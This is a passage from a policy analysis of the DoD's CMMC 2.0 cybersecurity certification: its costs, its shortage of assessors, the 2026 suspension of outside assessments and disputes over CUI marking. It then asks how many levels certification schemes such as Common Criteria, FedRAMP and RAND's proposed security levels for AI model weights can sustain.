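A fixed edition gives firms time to comply, but it delays widely accepted improvements. DoD included a practice on unsupported products in CMMC 1.0 in January 2020 and removed it in November 2021, and NIST added a requirement on them to its own standard in May 2024. As of October 2026, CMMC still does not require the machine shop to replace the old computer or keep it on a separate network.

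## Did three levels prove cheaper and easier to run?

DoD estimated that a small firm that needed a C3PAO would pay about half as much over three years under CMMC 2.0 as under CMMC 1.0, because DoD had dropped the custom practices and maturity processes. But the program was no easier to run. DoD still relied on a new profession of private assessors, which was much too small for the job, and in July 2026 it suspended outside assessments four months before it planned to start requiring them widely.

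### The rules and the estimates

DoD implemented CMMC 2.0 through two rules. The program rule of October 2024 set out the levels and assessments, and the procurement rule of September 2025 put them into contracts. Phase 1 of the rollout began on 10 November 2025 with self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2. DoD planned to add C3PAO assessments at Level 2 in November 2026 (Phase 2) and government assessments at Level 3 a year after that (Phase 3).

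In the program rule, the Department of Defense (DoD) kept CMMC 1.0's policy of extending the requirements to subcontractors. DoD could add CMMC to older contracts, but only by negotiating the change with the contractor.

The table below compares DoD's estimates of assessment costs under the three-level scheme with its estimates for CMMC 1.0. GAO puts the range across all assessment types at $4,042 to $117,768. Petronella Tech, a compliance vendor, breaks down the program rule's figures for C3PAO and government assessments. DoD estimated the numbers of firms at different times, and its Level 3 estimate dates from 2021.

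| Level | Who assesses | Firms expected | Small firm | Larger firm | Small firm at the nearest CMMC 1.0 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The firm | About 140,000 | At least $4,042 | At least $4,042 | $3,000 |
| 2 | The firm | Few | Less than with a C3PAO | Less than with a C3PAO | No equivalent |
| 2 | A C3PAO | About 76,000 | $104,670 | $117,768 | $51,096 |
| 3 | The government | About 500 | $12,802 | $44,445 | $70,065 (Level 4) or $110,091 (Level 5) |

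The amounts for C3PAO and government assessments cover three years. For a small firm at Level 2, the total includes $101,752 for the assessment and first affirmation, and $1,459 for each of the other two affirmations.

DoD therefore expected an assessment against 110 requirements to cost twice what it had earlier estimated for the same 110 plus 20 custom practices and three maturity processes. Inflation can explain only a small part of the increase. DoD probably knew better by 2024 how long the work takes. That may also explain why, by DoD's estimates, a yearly Level 1 self-assessment now costs more than a C3PAO's visit every three years would have cost in 2020.

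The machine shop with the missile drawings would still save money under CMMC 2.0. Over three years, CMMC 1.0 would have cost it about $202,000, including $151,000 for engineering to meet the custom practices and maturity processes. CMMC 2.0 would cost it $104,670 for the assessment and affirmations, with no new engineering. Both totals exclude the cost of meeting SP 800-171. The saving comes from cutting requirements, which DoD could have done without removing any levels.

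Merging the old Levels 4 and 5 into the new Level 3 simplified the model, but the estimated cost of the top level rose. DoD expected a small firm to spend $2.7 million on one-time engineering for the new Level 3 and $490,000 a year after that. For a larger firm, the figures were $21.1 million and $4.12 million. The old Level 5 had more requirements, but its estimated cost for a small firm was lower, at $1.23 million up front and $385,000 a year. A small firm that needed only the old Level 4 would have paid about a third of the new one-time cost.

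### How many firms got certificates

The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits C3PAOs for DoD, counted about 2,000 Level 2 certificates between early 2025 and August 2026. That is less than 3 percent of the 76,000 firms that DoD expected to need one. The Cyber AB also counted more than 110 C3PAOs and 1,100 certified assessors. There were five fully certified C3PAOs in November 2021, so the profession grew a lot despite a long wait for the rules.

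There were still too few assessors. DoD requires at least three certified assessors for each Level 2 assessment, so 1,100 people can form about 370 teams. If every assessor worked full-time and each team finished an assessment every two weeks, they could do roughly 9,000 a year. Renewing 76,000 certificates every three years would take about 25,000 assessments a year.

The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the rollout was due to finish. It also suggested ways to get there faster. Teams of two would raise the yearly capacity in this example to nearly 14,000. DoD could drop the government background investigation for assessors, which takes several months. Singer complained about these investigations in 2021, and DoD still required them five years later.

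GAO raised the problem in March 2026. DoD officials told its auditors that they had no documented plan for a shortage of private assessors, but that department leaders could issue waivers. GAO replied that waivers would not fix a shortage and that too many could undermine the program. DoD agreed to plan for such risks.

### What DoD suspended in July 2026

On 13 July 2026, DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended CMMC Phase 2. Duffey said the pause would retain companies that might otherwise have to leave defense work. Davies argued that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and only about 100 assessors could do them, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*.

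Both of her numbers are doubtful. The 100 assessors seem to be companies, since there were over 1,100 individual assessors, and DoD's own estimate of the firms that needed a C3PAO was 76,000. Even with better numbers, there were almost 700 firms for each C3PAO. Not all of these firms would have needed a certificate on 10 November, because the requirement only applied as DoD awarded new contracts, but many would probably have had to wait.

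DoD issued two memos that day that put every pending and future milestone of the rollout "in abeyance until further notice", according to National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements*. Contracting officers had to take C3PAO and Level 3 requirements out of open solicitations. They could wait until the next option period or routine modification to remove them from existing contracts, and contractors had to meet the old terms until then.

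The underlying security duties did not change, and firms must still submit their scores and yearly affirmations. DoD can still send its own staff to check selected firms against SP 800-171.

Sources disagreed about whether a DoD program could still ask for a C3PAO. Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026), in *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, told clients of the law firm Holland & Knight that it could, at its discretion. But National Law Review reported that programs may include only Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments, and the DoD CIO's website confirms this. DoD's later instruction to contracting officers also supports this.

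CMMC has therefore had only two working levels since July, and firms assess themselves at both. The machine shop now gets the same check as the contractor whose only CUI is personnel records. This is close to how things worked before CMMC. The main differences are that a senior official must make an affirmation each year and that a firm must have its self-assessment on file before it can win a contract that calls for one.

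### Where the $593,800 came from

DoD justified the suspension partly with cost estimates from the Small Business Administration. According to MeriTalk, the estimates were $593,800 per certification for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself.

The figures appear in a news release in which SBA (2026) praised the suspension. SBA attributed them to its own analysis and said total compliance costs "can reach" these amounts, but it did not explain in the release which costs it had counted, over how many years, or for what kind of firm. "Can reach" suggests high-end cases, but DoD's version reads more like a typical price.

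Other figures are much lower. Fuentes and colleagues put a small firm's first-year cost of meeting SP 800-171 at $148,200. Adding DoD's $104,670 for a C3PAO assessment gives about $253,000, less than half of SBA's figure. The chief executive of a five-person company told Congress in November that it had received a quote of just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any fixes it needed.

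The SBA figure is also hard to reconcile with the national total. Drawing on SBA's work, Davies said the later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year. In its release, SBA counted more than 120,000 small firms that would have to seek compliance. If each spent $593,800, the total would be about $71 billion, or $12 billion a year over six years. Many could have assessed themselves, but even if all of them did, at $388,600 each, the total would still be nearly $8 billion a year. So either most firms would pay far less than SBA's amounts, or the two estimates cover different things.

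We also can't use the $7 billion to judge whether CMMC 2.0 costs more than CMMC 1.0. DoD had estimated that the five-level version would cost $6.5 billion a year, but that estimate was in 2016 dollars and excluded the cost of SP 800-171, which SBA's total compliance costs probably include.

SBA estimates that a firm that assesses itself would still pay $388,600, or 65 percent of what a firm assessed by a C3PAO would pay. If SBA is right, most of the cost it objected to remains after the suspension. The $205,200 difference is almost twice what DoD expected an outside assessment to cost.

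### What industry told the task force

DoD also set up a task force to review CMMC in 60 days. Davies promised to publish its report and said the changes could range from an overhaul to "small tweaks", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). She and Duffey did not rule out canceling CMMC.

The SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced the seven questions DoD asked industry. The questions covered the biggest costs, the most and least useful security measures, commercial alternatives, self-assessments, and reforms to cut costs or improve resilience. DoD did not ask whether three was the right number of levels.

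Davies said in September that DoD had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that more than half favored pausing CMMC and reforming it to some degree. MeriTalk reports that DoD also held listening sessions with over 3,000 people. Firms unhappy with CMMC had more reason to write in, so the responses can't be treated as a poll of contractors. "Some level of reform" is also a position that almost everyone shares, including the Cyber AB, which wants to keep outside assessments.

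A common complaint was that DoD or a prime contractor had wrongly marked information as CUI. Federal News Network's *CMMC review* (2026) reports that uncertainty about CUI was the issue small businesses raised most often with SBA's Office of Advocacy. Some DoD officials put a CUI marking at the bottom of every email, and the Office of Advocacy said that DoD had in some cases treated public information as CUI. The government's list of CUI has more than 100 categories, from defense technology to archaeological sites.

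A wrong marking is expensive because the information a company handles determines its level. If a prime contractor marks an ordinary drawing of a bracket as CUI and sends it to a machine shop, the shop must meet 110 requirements instead of 15 basic safeguards. Treating everything as CUI is safer for the shop than questioning the marking, which risks losing the order, or breaking its contract if the marking turns out to be right.

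In 2021, small firms feared that prime contractors would demand a higher level than the work required, but there was little evidence of this then. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, told the task force that primes now demand Level 2 from every subcontractor, including machine shops that make commercial products and never see CUI. This is the group's own claim, but other industry groups made similar complaints.

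Clearer marking would not always take firms out of Level 2, because some that now think they hold no CUI would find out that they do. Officials also fail to mark some information that needs protection, and a contractor can create CUI itself while doing the work, for instance by writing a technical report.

### The September instruction and the November hearing

DoD made the suspension firmer without waiting for the task force. On 3 September, John Tenaglia, head of its contracting policy office, issued a class deviation, an instruction to depart from the normal purchasing rules across a group of contracts. Under it, contracting officers had to remove C3PAO requirements from active solicitations and existing contracts but leave the basic security duties in place, according to MeriTalk.

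Six days later, Davies described two lessons from the responses. She said that compliance only checks a firm at one point in time and does not amount to security, and that it burdens smaller firms more. She also said that CMMC did nothing to help a manufacturer keep its production line running through an attack.

Her point about timing is right, but a self-assessment also checks a firm at one point in time, and is less independent. At present, a certified firm that makes a significant change to its network has to pay for a complete new assessment, which may discourage it from replacing old equipment. The Cyber AB proposed a better remedy than self-assessment, which would let C3PAOs check only what has changed and have DoD reduce the burden on firms that monitor their systems continuously.

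The gap in protecting production lines exists partly because DoD dropped the custom practices on backups. Adding resilience requirements would make the program more useful to DoD, but it would also raise costs, which the review was supposed to reduce.

On 27 October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to deal with the program's long-standing problems. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, gave the task force's main conclusion at a House Small Business subcommittee hearing on 18 November. He said it had found that clearer marking of CUI could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. It is unclear whether the task force also wants to change the levels, and MeriTalk's account of the hearing mentions no such proposal. The pause was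 still in force at the time.

Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, described a problem that better marking can't fix. Her company sends parts to suppliers for work such as heat treatment, and the suppliers need the engineering drawing to do it. She said she could not black out the sensitive information in a drawing without removing details the supplier needs. If the drawing really is CUI, a small heat-treatment shop has to meet all 110 requirements or give up the work.

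Lattie and another witness proposed letting such suppliers work with the drawings in a secure online environment that someone else runs. Small-business witnesses had suggested much the same thing in 2021. That environment would help with files on a screen, but Giddens pointed out that shop-floor workers would still need some printed drawings.

### The case for outside assessors

CMMC still had defenders, including Katie Arrington, who had presented the five-level version in 2020 and later served as DoD's CIO. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) argued that DoD should improve the program rather than loosen the standard.

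The Cyber AB made the most detailed case for outside assessment. It argued that private assessors were needed because self-assessment had already failed and DoD could not inspect so many firms itself. The Cyber AB depends on CMMC for its existence, so it was likely to reach this conclusion, but DoD's audits before 2020 support its claim that self-assessment had failed.

The Cyber AB's own experience supports this too. It had to meet SP 800-171 itself, and it admitted that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the official one by DIBCAC. It said that IT staff who report a gap to their managers may look as if they have done a bad job. This is a believable reason why even honest companies might score themselves too high.

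The Cyber AB was less convincing when it argued that small firms can afford to comply. About 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, and they have passed the same assessment. But a C3PAO is a cybersecurity company whose own experts can do much of the work, while a machine shop has to hire someone to do it.

MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78 percent of contractors surveyed in summer 2026, after the suspension, were still working toward certification or already had a Level 2 certificate from a third party. The other 22 percent had delayed or slowed down. The survey was run by Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, so the firms that answered are probably more committed to CMMC than most, and the true share that slowed down could be much higher.

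The survey also suggests that the suspension will not save every subcontractor the cost of an assessment. Only 23 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing their requirements for subcontractors, and 40 percent were undecided. A prime can still require a certificate for its own orders even though DoD no longer does, and little has changed for a shop that sells mainly to a prime that requires one.

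### Can lawsuits replace assessors?

With outside assessments suspended, DoD relies more on firms' fear of being caught making false statements. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly or recklessly makes a false claim to the government can owe three times the damages plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. Fuentes and colleagues warned that the suspension increases contractors' legal risk, because an executive who signs the yearly affirmation no longer has a C3PAO's report to back it up. They cited a $4.6 million settlement over inflated scores and an $875,000 settlement over missing security measures and false scores.

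A larger case followed on 3 November 2026, when the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that consultants had told the companies in November 2018 that they lacked dozens of required measures, which would have given them a score of -59 out of 110. It said consultants found serious gaps again in September 2024, when the score would have been 21. It also said that one company had submitted no current assessment for almost four years and that the other company's assessment did not meet the rules. The government did not allege a data breach, and the companies did not admit liability.

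A $13 million settlement will worry other executives, and it shows that a firm can face a large bill even if nobody has stolen anything. But the settlement came eight years after the first warning, and the case began with a lawsuit by the companies' former director of cybersecurity, who received $2.35 million. A six-person machine shop doesn't have a director of cybersecurity, and a lawyer may not think it worth suing. I expect the False Claims Act to make large contractors more careful about their scores, but to have much less effect on small suppliers who don't know their scores are wrong.

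### What the remaining cost comes from

For a small firm starting from scratch, the largest cost is meeting the 110 requirements, which takes $148,200 in the first year, or almost 60 percent of the $253,000 total. The C3PAO assessment makes up the rest. The Cyber AB agrees that implementing and maintaining the requirements costs contractors the most. Its own main expenses included an outside IT provider, special Microsoft licenses and a practice assessment. It also complained about the volume of paperwork, much of which it thought did little for security.

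The outside assessment is nevertheless a burden, mostly for small firms. DoD expected it to cost a larger firm only about $13,000 more than a small one. Fuentes and colleagues put the first-year cost of the 110 requirements at $543,400 for larger firms, so the assessment would be about 18 percent of their total, compared with 41 percent for a small firm. Suspending C3PAO assessments therefore does help small firms, as DoD said, but it also removes the part of CMMC that showed whether their security was any good.

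Over-marking adds to both costs because it increases the number of firms that have to pay them. If clearer marking took a tenth of the 76,000 firms out of Level 2, and all of those firms were small and had yet to start, together they would save up to $1.9 billion without making sensitive information such as missile drawings less safe. Nobody knows whether a tenth is realistic, since DoD has never had a reliable count of the firms that hold CUI.

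By comparison, the number of levels makes little difference to a firm with CUI. The only proposal to remove a level came from the Cyber AB, which suggested that DoD consider dropping Level 1 because protecting FCI may not be worth the cost to small firms. Each yearly Level 1 self-assessment costs at least $4,042, so 140,000 firms would spend more than $560 million a year. C3PAO assessments for 76,000 firms would cost about $2.7 billion a year. Dropping Level 1 would save some of that $560 million, though none for the machine shop, and the separate federal clause would still require the 15 safeguards.

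Associated Builders and Contractors, a construction trade group, wanted more distinctions instead. According to Federal News Network, it asked DoD to treat a firm that only views CUI on a prime contractor's certified system differently from one that stores it on its own computers. This would complicate the rules, but it could save a small subcontractor far more than a change in the number of levels would, because the subcontractor might no longer have to build its own secure network.

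## What decides how many levels a certification scheme can keep?

A level is likely to last if buyers ask for it and it serves a purpose that the other levels do not. CMMC 1.0's Level 1 (for FCI) and Level 3 (for CUI) met both conditions and survive in CMMC 2.0, where the old Level 3 is now Level 2. The number of firms at a level seems to matter less. DoD dropped the old Level 2, which it had expected about 16,000 small firms to use, but created a new top level for about 500 companies.

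### Five conditions for a level to last

Firms pay for a certificate because it helps them win work, so a level needs a buyer that asks for it. The buyer also needs a way to choose between levels, which is easy if each level protects a different kind of information or defends against a different kind of attacker, but hard if two levels differ only in how much security they require.

A level also needs upkeep, which is easier if an outside body such as NIST maintains the requirements, because the scheme's owner then does not have to write and update them. Enough firms must need the level to justify the cost of its guides and training, and to give assessors regular practice. Assessors must also be able to distinguish the level from the one below it. If two assessors could examine the same machine shop and put it at different levels, a buyer would learn little from its certificate.

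The table scores CMMC 1.0's levels on these five conditions, using DoD's model document and its forecasts for small firms.

| Condition | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A buyer asks for it | Yes, as the minimum for nearly all contracts | No | Yes | Yes, but rarely | Yes, but rarely |
| It answers to a distinct kind of information or attacker | Yes, FCI | No | Yes, CUI | Only jointly with Level 5 | Only jointly with Level 4 |
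| An outside body maintains its practices | Yes, all 17 | Mostly, 65 of 72 | Mostly, 110 of 130 | Partly, 121 of 156 | Partly, 125 of 171 |
| Enough firms need it | Yes, 97,992 | No, 16,334 by choice | Yes, 48,999 | Doubtful, 33 | Doubtful, 33 |
| Assessors can tell it from the level below | No level below | Probably | Probably | Probably | Doubtful |

Level 1 did well on all of these conditions, and Level 3 fell short mainly because of its 20 custom practices, which DoD later removed. Level 2 had more basic problems. NIST maintained 65 of its practices, but DoD had chosen which 65 to include and planned no contracts that would require that selection. Levels 4 and 5 had the same clear purpose, protecting CUI that advanced attackers want. The conditions would have favored a single level for that purpose, which DoD adopted in 2021.

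Some of these scores rest on thin evidence. DoD never put a CMMC 1.0 level into a contract, so the scores for buyers are based on its plans. Its forecasts used almost the same shares for Levels 1 to 3 in every year of the rollout and identical numbers for Levels 4 and 5, so they look like planning assumptions rather than counts of firms whose work needed each level.

The scores for assessors are based mostly on judgment. DoD published assessment guides only for Levels 1 and 3, so nobody could test whether assessors would agree about the other levels. Assessors could probably have recognized a Level 4 firm by its round-the-clock security operations center. Level 5 would have been harder to recognize in a small firm, because standardizing security across the organization means little at a single site.

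It is also no surprise that these conditions fit CMMC, since they come partly from studying it. Other schemes are a fairer test.

### A simple model

The conditions do not specify how many firms are enough. A simple model can help, though it was made only as an illustration and DoD did not use it.

Suppose DoD removes a level, so that the firms there have to meet the next one up. N is the number of firms for which the removed level was the right one. The saving, s, is what each of them avoids paying every year as long as the level exists. F is the yearly cost of maintaining the level's guides, training and assessors. The level is worth keeping when:

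N × s > F

DoD did not publish F for any level. It expected the government to spend $8.9 million a year on CMMC 1.0, or about $1.8 million per level if split equally. The example below assumes F is $2 million. The other numbers come from DoD's forecasts and yearly cost averages for small firms.

| | Thinly used level (1.0 Level 4) | Busy level (1.0 Level 1) |
|---|---|---|
| N, firms | 33 | 97,992 |
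| s, saving per firm each year | $111,088 | $27,050 |
| N × s | $3.7 million | $2.65 billion |
| F, assumed | $2 million | $2 million |
| Firms needed to cover F | 19 | 74 |

Level 1 would be worth keeping even if F were a thousand times larger. The true saving is probably bigger, because DoD's figures leave out the cost of meeting SP 800-171. A boot maker that held only a delivery schedule had never had to follow that standard. At Level 2, it would have had to pay for 48 of NIST's requirements as well as the custom practices and the processes.

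Level 4 also passes, but narrowly enough that the result depends on F. If F were $5 million, the level would need 46 firms. Even at $2 million, it would not have paid for itself for several years, since DoD expected only 12 small firms at Level 4 by the end of the fourth year and 19 by the end of the fifth. Larger firms would have shortened that time, but DoD gave no forecast for them in the interim rule. The model therefore shows only that DoD had little to gain from a Level 4, not that it was wrong to have one.

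The saving also depends on what DoD puts at the next level. If we spread the costs over the same periods, the new Level 3 would cost a small firm about $629,000 a year, which is $257,000 more than the old Level 4. For 33 firms, the difference is about $8.5 million a year. The comparison is rough because DoD made the two estimates four years apart, but it suggests that removing a level can be expensive for the few firms that needed it.

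The model can easily mislead if N includes firms that a level does not suit. DoD expected 16,334 small firms at Level 2, but they were on their way to Level 3 because they wanted work involving CUI, and Level 2 did not qualify them for it. Level 2 was therefore the right level for none of them, and N was zero. Counting them all would have made the case for Level 2 seem overwhelming, with savings of $522 million a year, because each firm would have paid $31,959 a year less than at Level 3.

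### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is the security lost when DoD places a firm too low. The model assumes that every firm moves up when its level disappears, but DoD could let some move down. A program office might decide that a supplier of radar parts can't afford the new Level 3 and accept the new Level 2 instead. The supplier would save money, but its drawings would be easier to steal.

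Adding a level can cause the same harm, because it gives a program office one more boundary at which to choose too low. Five levels have four such boundaries, and three levels have two. If an office puts a supplier at the old Level 4 when the work needed Level 5, the model counts the supplier's annual saving of $111,088 as a benefit.

The loss would not have to be large to change the result. In the example, Level 4 saves firms about $1.7 million a year more than it costs to maintain. One additional theft every ten years would outweigh that saving if the stolen design was worth more than $17 million. DoD never estimated how many thefts each level would prevent, so nobody can reliably estimate this loss.

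The model doesn't apply to the top level of a scheme, because firms there have no higher level to move up to. The case for a top level has to rest on the attacks it would stop.

### Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment, has seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The levels describe how rigorously a laboratory examined a product, not how many protections the product has. Common Criteria's *Certified Products List* gives the following numbers of certificates current in mid-2025.

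| EAL1 | EAL2 | EAL3 | EAL4 | EAL5 | EAL6 | EAL7 | No EAL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 255 | 102 | 373 | 353 | 171 | 5 | 507 | 1,786 |

All seven of the Common Criteria's evaluation assurance levels (EALs) are in use, but EAL2, EAL4, EAL5 and EAL6 account for 90 percent of the products with an EAL. Five products are at EAL7, which doesn't necessarily mean the level has failed. Hardly anyone would notice if the standard's owners removed it, but keeping it may also take very few resources.

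A 2014 agreement limits how far these certificates count abroad. According to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*, member countries recognize one another's certificates up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 for products that meet shared requirements for their type. If a product doesn't meet shared requirements, other members treat a higher certificate as EAL2. Yet 529 products have certificates at EAL5 or above. Some customers evidently want the higher levels even when other countries don't fully recognize them.

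Those customers seem concentrated in a few places. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued 508 of the 529 certificates at EAL5 or above. Many of these are probably for chips and smart cards, the largest product category on the list. The United States issued 181 certificates, none with a level. It checks products against requirements written for each product type, so a firewall buyer can ask for one that meets the firewall requirements and doesn't need a general scale.

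This approach is spreading. Of the certificates still active in mid-2025, 22 percent of those issued in 2021 had no level, compared with 37 percent of those issued in 2024. Vendors that do use a level often go beyond it. Of the 1,279 certificates with an EAL, 1,128 have a plus sign, which means the laboratory also checked some requirements from outside that level. Apparently, seven levels are too many for some buyers and don't provide the distinctions that others want.

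### FIPS 140

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. It has four levels, which differ largely in physical protection. A Level 2 device, for instance, must show signs of any tampering, and a Level 3 device must also resist it.

There is no official count of certificates at each of the standard's four levels. NIST listed 754 active certificates in mid-November 2026, but the list shows only each module's vendor, name, type and date. A few module names include the level. Motorola Solutions, for example, has separate certificates for Level 2 and Level 3 versions of two of its encryption products. It probably wouldn't pay for both unless some customers wanted Level 3 and others were content with Level 2.

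*FIPS 140*, a page from the sec-certs research project on security certificates, charts modules at all four levels, so Level 4 has had some use. *Cryptographic Testing*, where the testing laboratory atsec lists its 521 certificates, shows Level 1 for the six most recent as of late June 2026. That fits the idea that most vendors stop at the lowest level their customers accept, but six certificates from one laboratory are far too few to establish it.

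### FedRAMP

In a recent request for comment, FedRAMP, the cloud approval program, proposed going from three levels to six. The existing levels were Low, Moderate and High, with a lighter version of Low for simple services. Four of the six numbered levels matched these categories, and Levels 4 and 6 were new. A Level 3 service would have provided enough information for a moderate-risk decision "in most cases", and a Level 4 service "in almost every case". A Level 4 provider would also have met nearly all of FedRAMP's recommendations and needed no corrective action for a year.

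FedRAMP did not adopt the two new levels. *From Authorization to Certification*, a blog post by Coalfire, which does FedRAMP assessments, reports that in February 2026 FedRAMP decided on four classes, A to D, that follow the existing categories. Class B covers the old Low and its lighter version, Class C is Moderate, and Class D is High. This fits the condition that assessors must be able to tell a level from the one below, since two assessors could easily disagree about where "most" ends and "almost every" begins.

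FedRAMP's new Class A is for pilot projects with little or no risk, and *Choosing a Certification Class* advises most newcomers to start there. Like CMMC 1.0's Level 2, it is a step toward a higher level. But a provider with Class A can sell to an agency, if only for a pilot, whereas a Level 2 certificate would have qualified a firm for nothing beyond Level 1 work. A level meant as a step toward a higher one may therefore last if buyers accept it for some real purpose.

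It is too early to know whether Class A will work, because the new rules do not become mandatory until 1 January 2027, according to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026). Knox Systems' *FedRAMP Levels Explained* warns that preparation for a lower level does not carry over to a higher one. Knox sells cloud services to companies seeking FedRAMP approval, so it has an interest in discouraging them from working their way up alone. But if it is right, Class A will do less to help companies reach higher levels than FedRAMP hopes.

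There is no official breakdown of use by level for FedRAMP either. Knox puts High at about 16 percent of listed services, though fewer than half of those are fully authorized. It puts Moderate at about 80 percent of authorized services and describes Low as a small minority. FedRAMP kept the Low category anyway, as part of Class B. A little-used level at the bottom of a scheme may take little effort to keep when NIST already maintains its requirements, as it does for Low.

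FedRAMP also weakens the case for requiring each level to match a distinct kind of information or attacker. Its classes only loosely match the sensitivity of an agency's system, and an agency may use a Class B service inside a Moderate system if the agency adds other protections. FedRAMP stresses that a class shows how much assurance a provider gives, not how secure the service is. Common Criteria's levels work similarly. A level can therefore last without a distinct threat behind it, as long as buyers differ in how much evidence they need.

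### DoD's cloud levels

DoD rates cloud services on a separate scale from CMMC, which the DoD Cyber Exchange website lists as Impact Levels 2, 4, 5 and 6. The scale once had six levels, but DoD merged Level 1 into Level 2 and Level 3 into Level 4. It kept the old numbers for the remaining levels, so users did not have to learn new meanings for familiar numbers. DoD had already made these changes when it designed CMMC with five levels.

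At Level 2, DoD accepts a service that already has a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. This leaves most of the upkeep to another program, as CMMC 2.0 does by using NIST's standards. The list doesn't give official totals for each level, and some of its entries are services that DoD has not yet approved for operational use.

### Is there a maximum number of levels?

No research seems to support a general limit on how many levels a scheme can keep. FIPS 140, FedRAMP and DoD's cloud scale all have four levels, and most Common Criteria certificates with a level fall into four of the seven, but these few well-known schemes aren't a representative sample and don't establish a limit of about four. They also certify different things. Common Criteria and FIPS 140 cover products, FedRAMP covers services, and CMMC covers a firm's network. A vendor can sell one version of a chip at Level 2 and another at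 Level 3, but a six-person machine shop can't easily run two networks at different levels.

The comparison most strongly supports the claim that a level needs a buyer. The levels that Common Criteria vendors use vary widely by country, and FedRAMP's new transitional level at least has a use that CMMC's lacked. The claim that a level needs many firms has the weakest support, since levels with very few users survive in Common Criteria and CMMC 2.0.

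CMMC is a particularly poor basis for a general rule, because DoD abandoned the five-level version before any contract used it. Nobody found out whether program offices would have confused Levels 4 and 5, or whether thousands of small firms would have paid to stop at Level 2. The three-level version does not prove that three is the right number, because DoD suspended outside assessments before contracts routinely required them at Level 2 or Level 3.

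## How many levels could a scheme for AI model weights sustain?

A scheme for certifying the security of AI model weights could probably sustain two levels in the next few years, and perhaps a third later. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposed five levels, SL1 to SL5. SL3 is the best candidate for a certificate now, and SL4 could follow once experts agree on what it requires. SL5 is more useful as a planning target, since the group drafting a standard for it is aiming for 2028 or 2029. SL1 and SL2 are easier to check, but they don't cover the attackers that buyers of advanced AI have most reason to fear.

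A model's weights contain nearly all of its capabilities and are expensive to produce. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy is cheap, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights. A thief who runs the model privately escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring, so the theft of a model with dangerous capabilities could harm the public as well as the developer.

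### RAND's five levels

RAND defined each level by the attacker a system should withstand, then listed the minimum measures it would need. The levels are cumulative, like those of CMMC 1.0.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of measures | Outside standards among the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training | Zero trust model, "Traditional" stage |
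| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, outside security reviews | Zero trust model, "Initial" stage; NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program, two independent security layers | Zero trust model, "Advanced" stage; SP 800-171; in future, CMMC 2.0 Level 3 |
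| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers | Zero trust model, "Optimal" stage; FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret information |

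The zero trust model comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Under zero trust, a network checks each request instead of assuming that users already inside it are safe.

In the table, CMMC 2.0 Level 3 is one item within RAND's SL3. DoD designed Level 3 to protect against advanced persistent threats, but RAND treats it as only part of what a developer needs to protect against criminals and insiders.

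RAND designed the levels to give developers and policymakers a shared understanding of how much security a set of measures provides, not for certification. It also wanted to support developers' own safety policies, which match protections to a model's risks and often define their levels by type of attacker. RAND called its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and meant them to inform security teams' decisions, not replace them.

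RAND has since applied the same approach to research ideas, which can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) again proposes five cumulative levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker, and describes the framework as "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

### Where the lines come from

To decide which measures belonged at which level, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to an armed break-in. With the help of 32 experts, it scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. It generally put a defense against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack.

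Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for every attacker up to SL3 and scored above 1 only for state attackers. This is the best evidence for a boundary between SL3 and SL4, because a developer could protect itself well against criminals and still have no defense against any of the eight.

The other boundaries are less natural. RAND described its classes of attacker as thresholds along a continuum. It put criminals and insiders in the same class because defending against either takes a similar investment, although some of the measures differ. Another scheme could reasonably give insiders their own level.

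The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, which would mean the two higher levels add cost without adding much security. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If they are right, an SL5 certificate would be worse than none, because a buyer might rely on it.

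### The work on SL5

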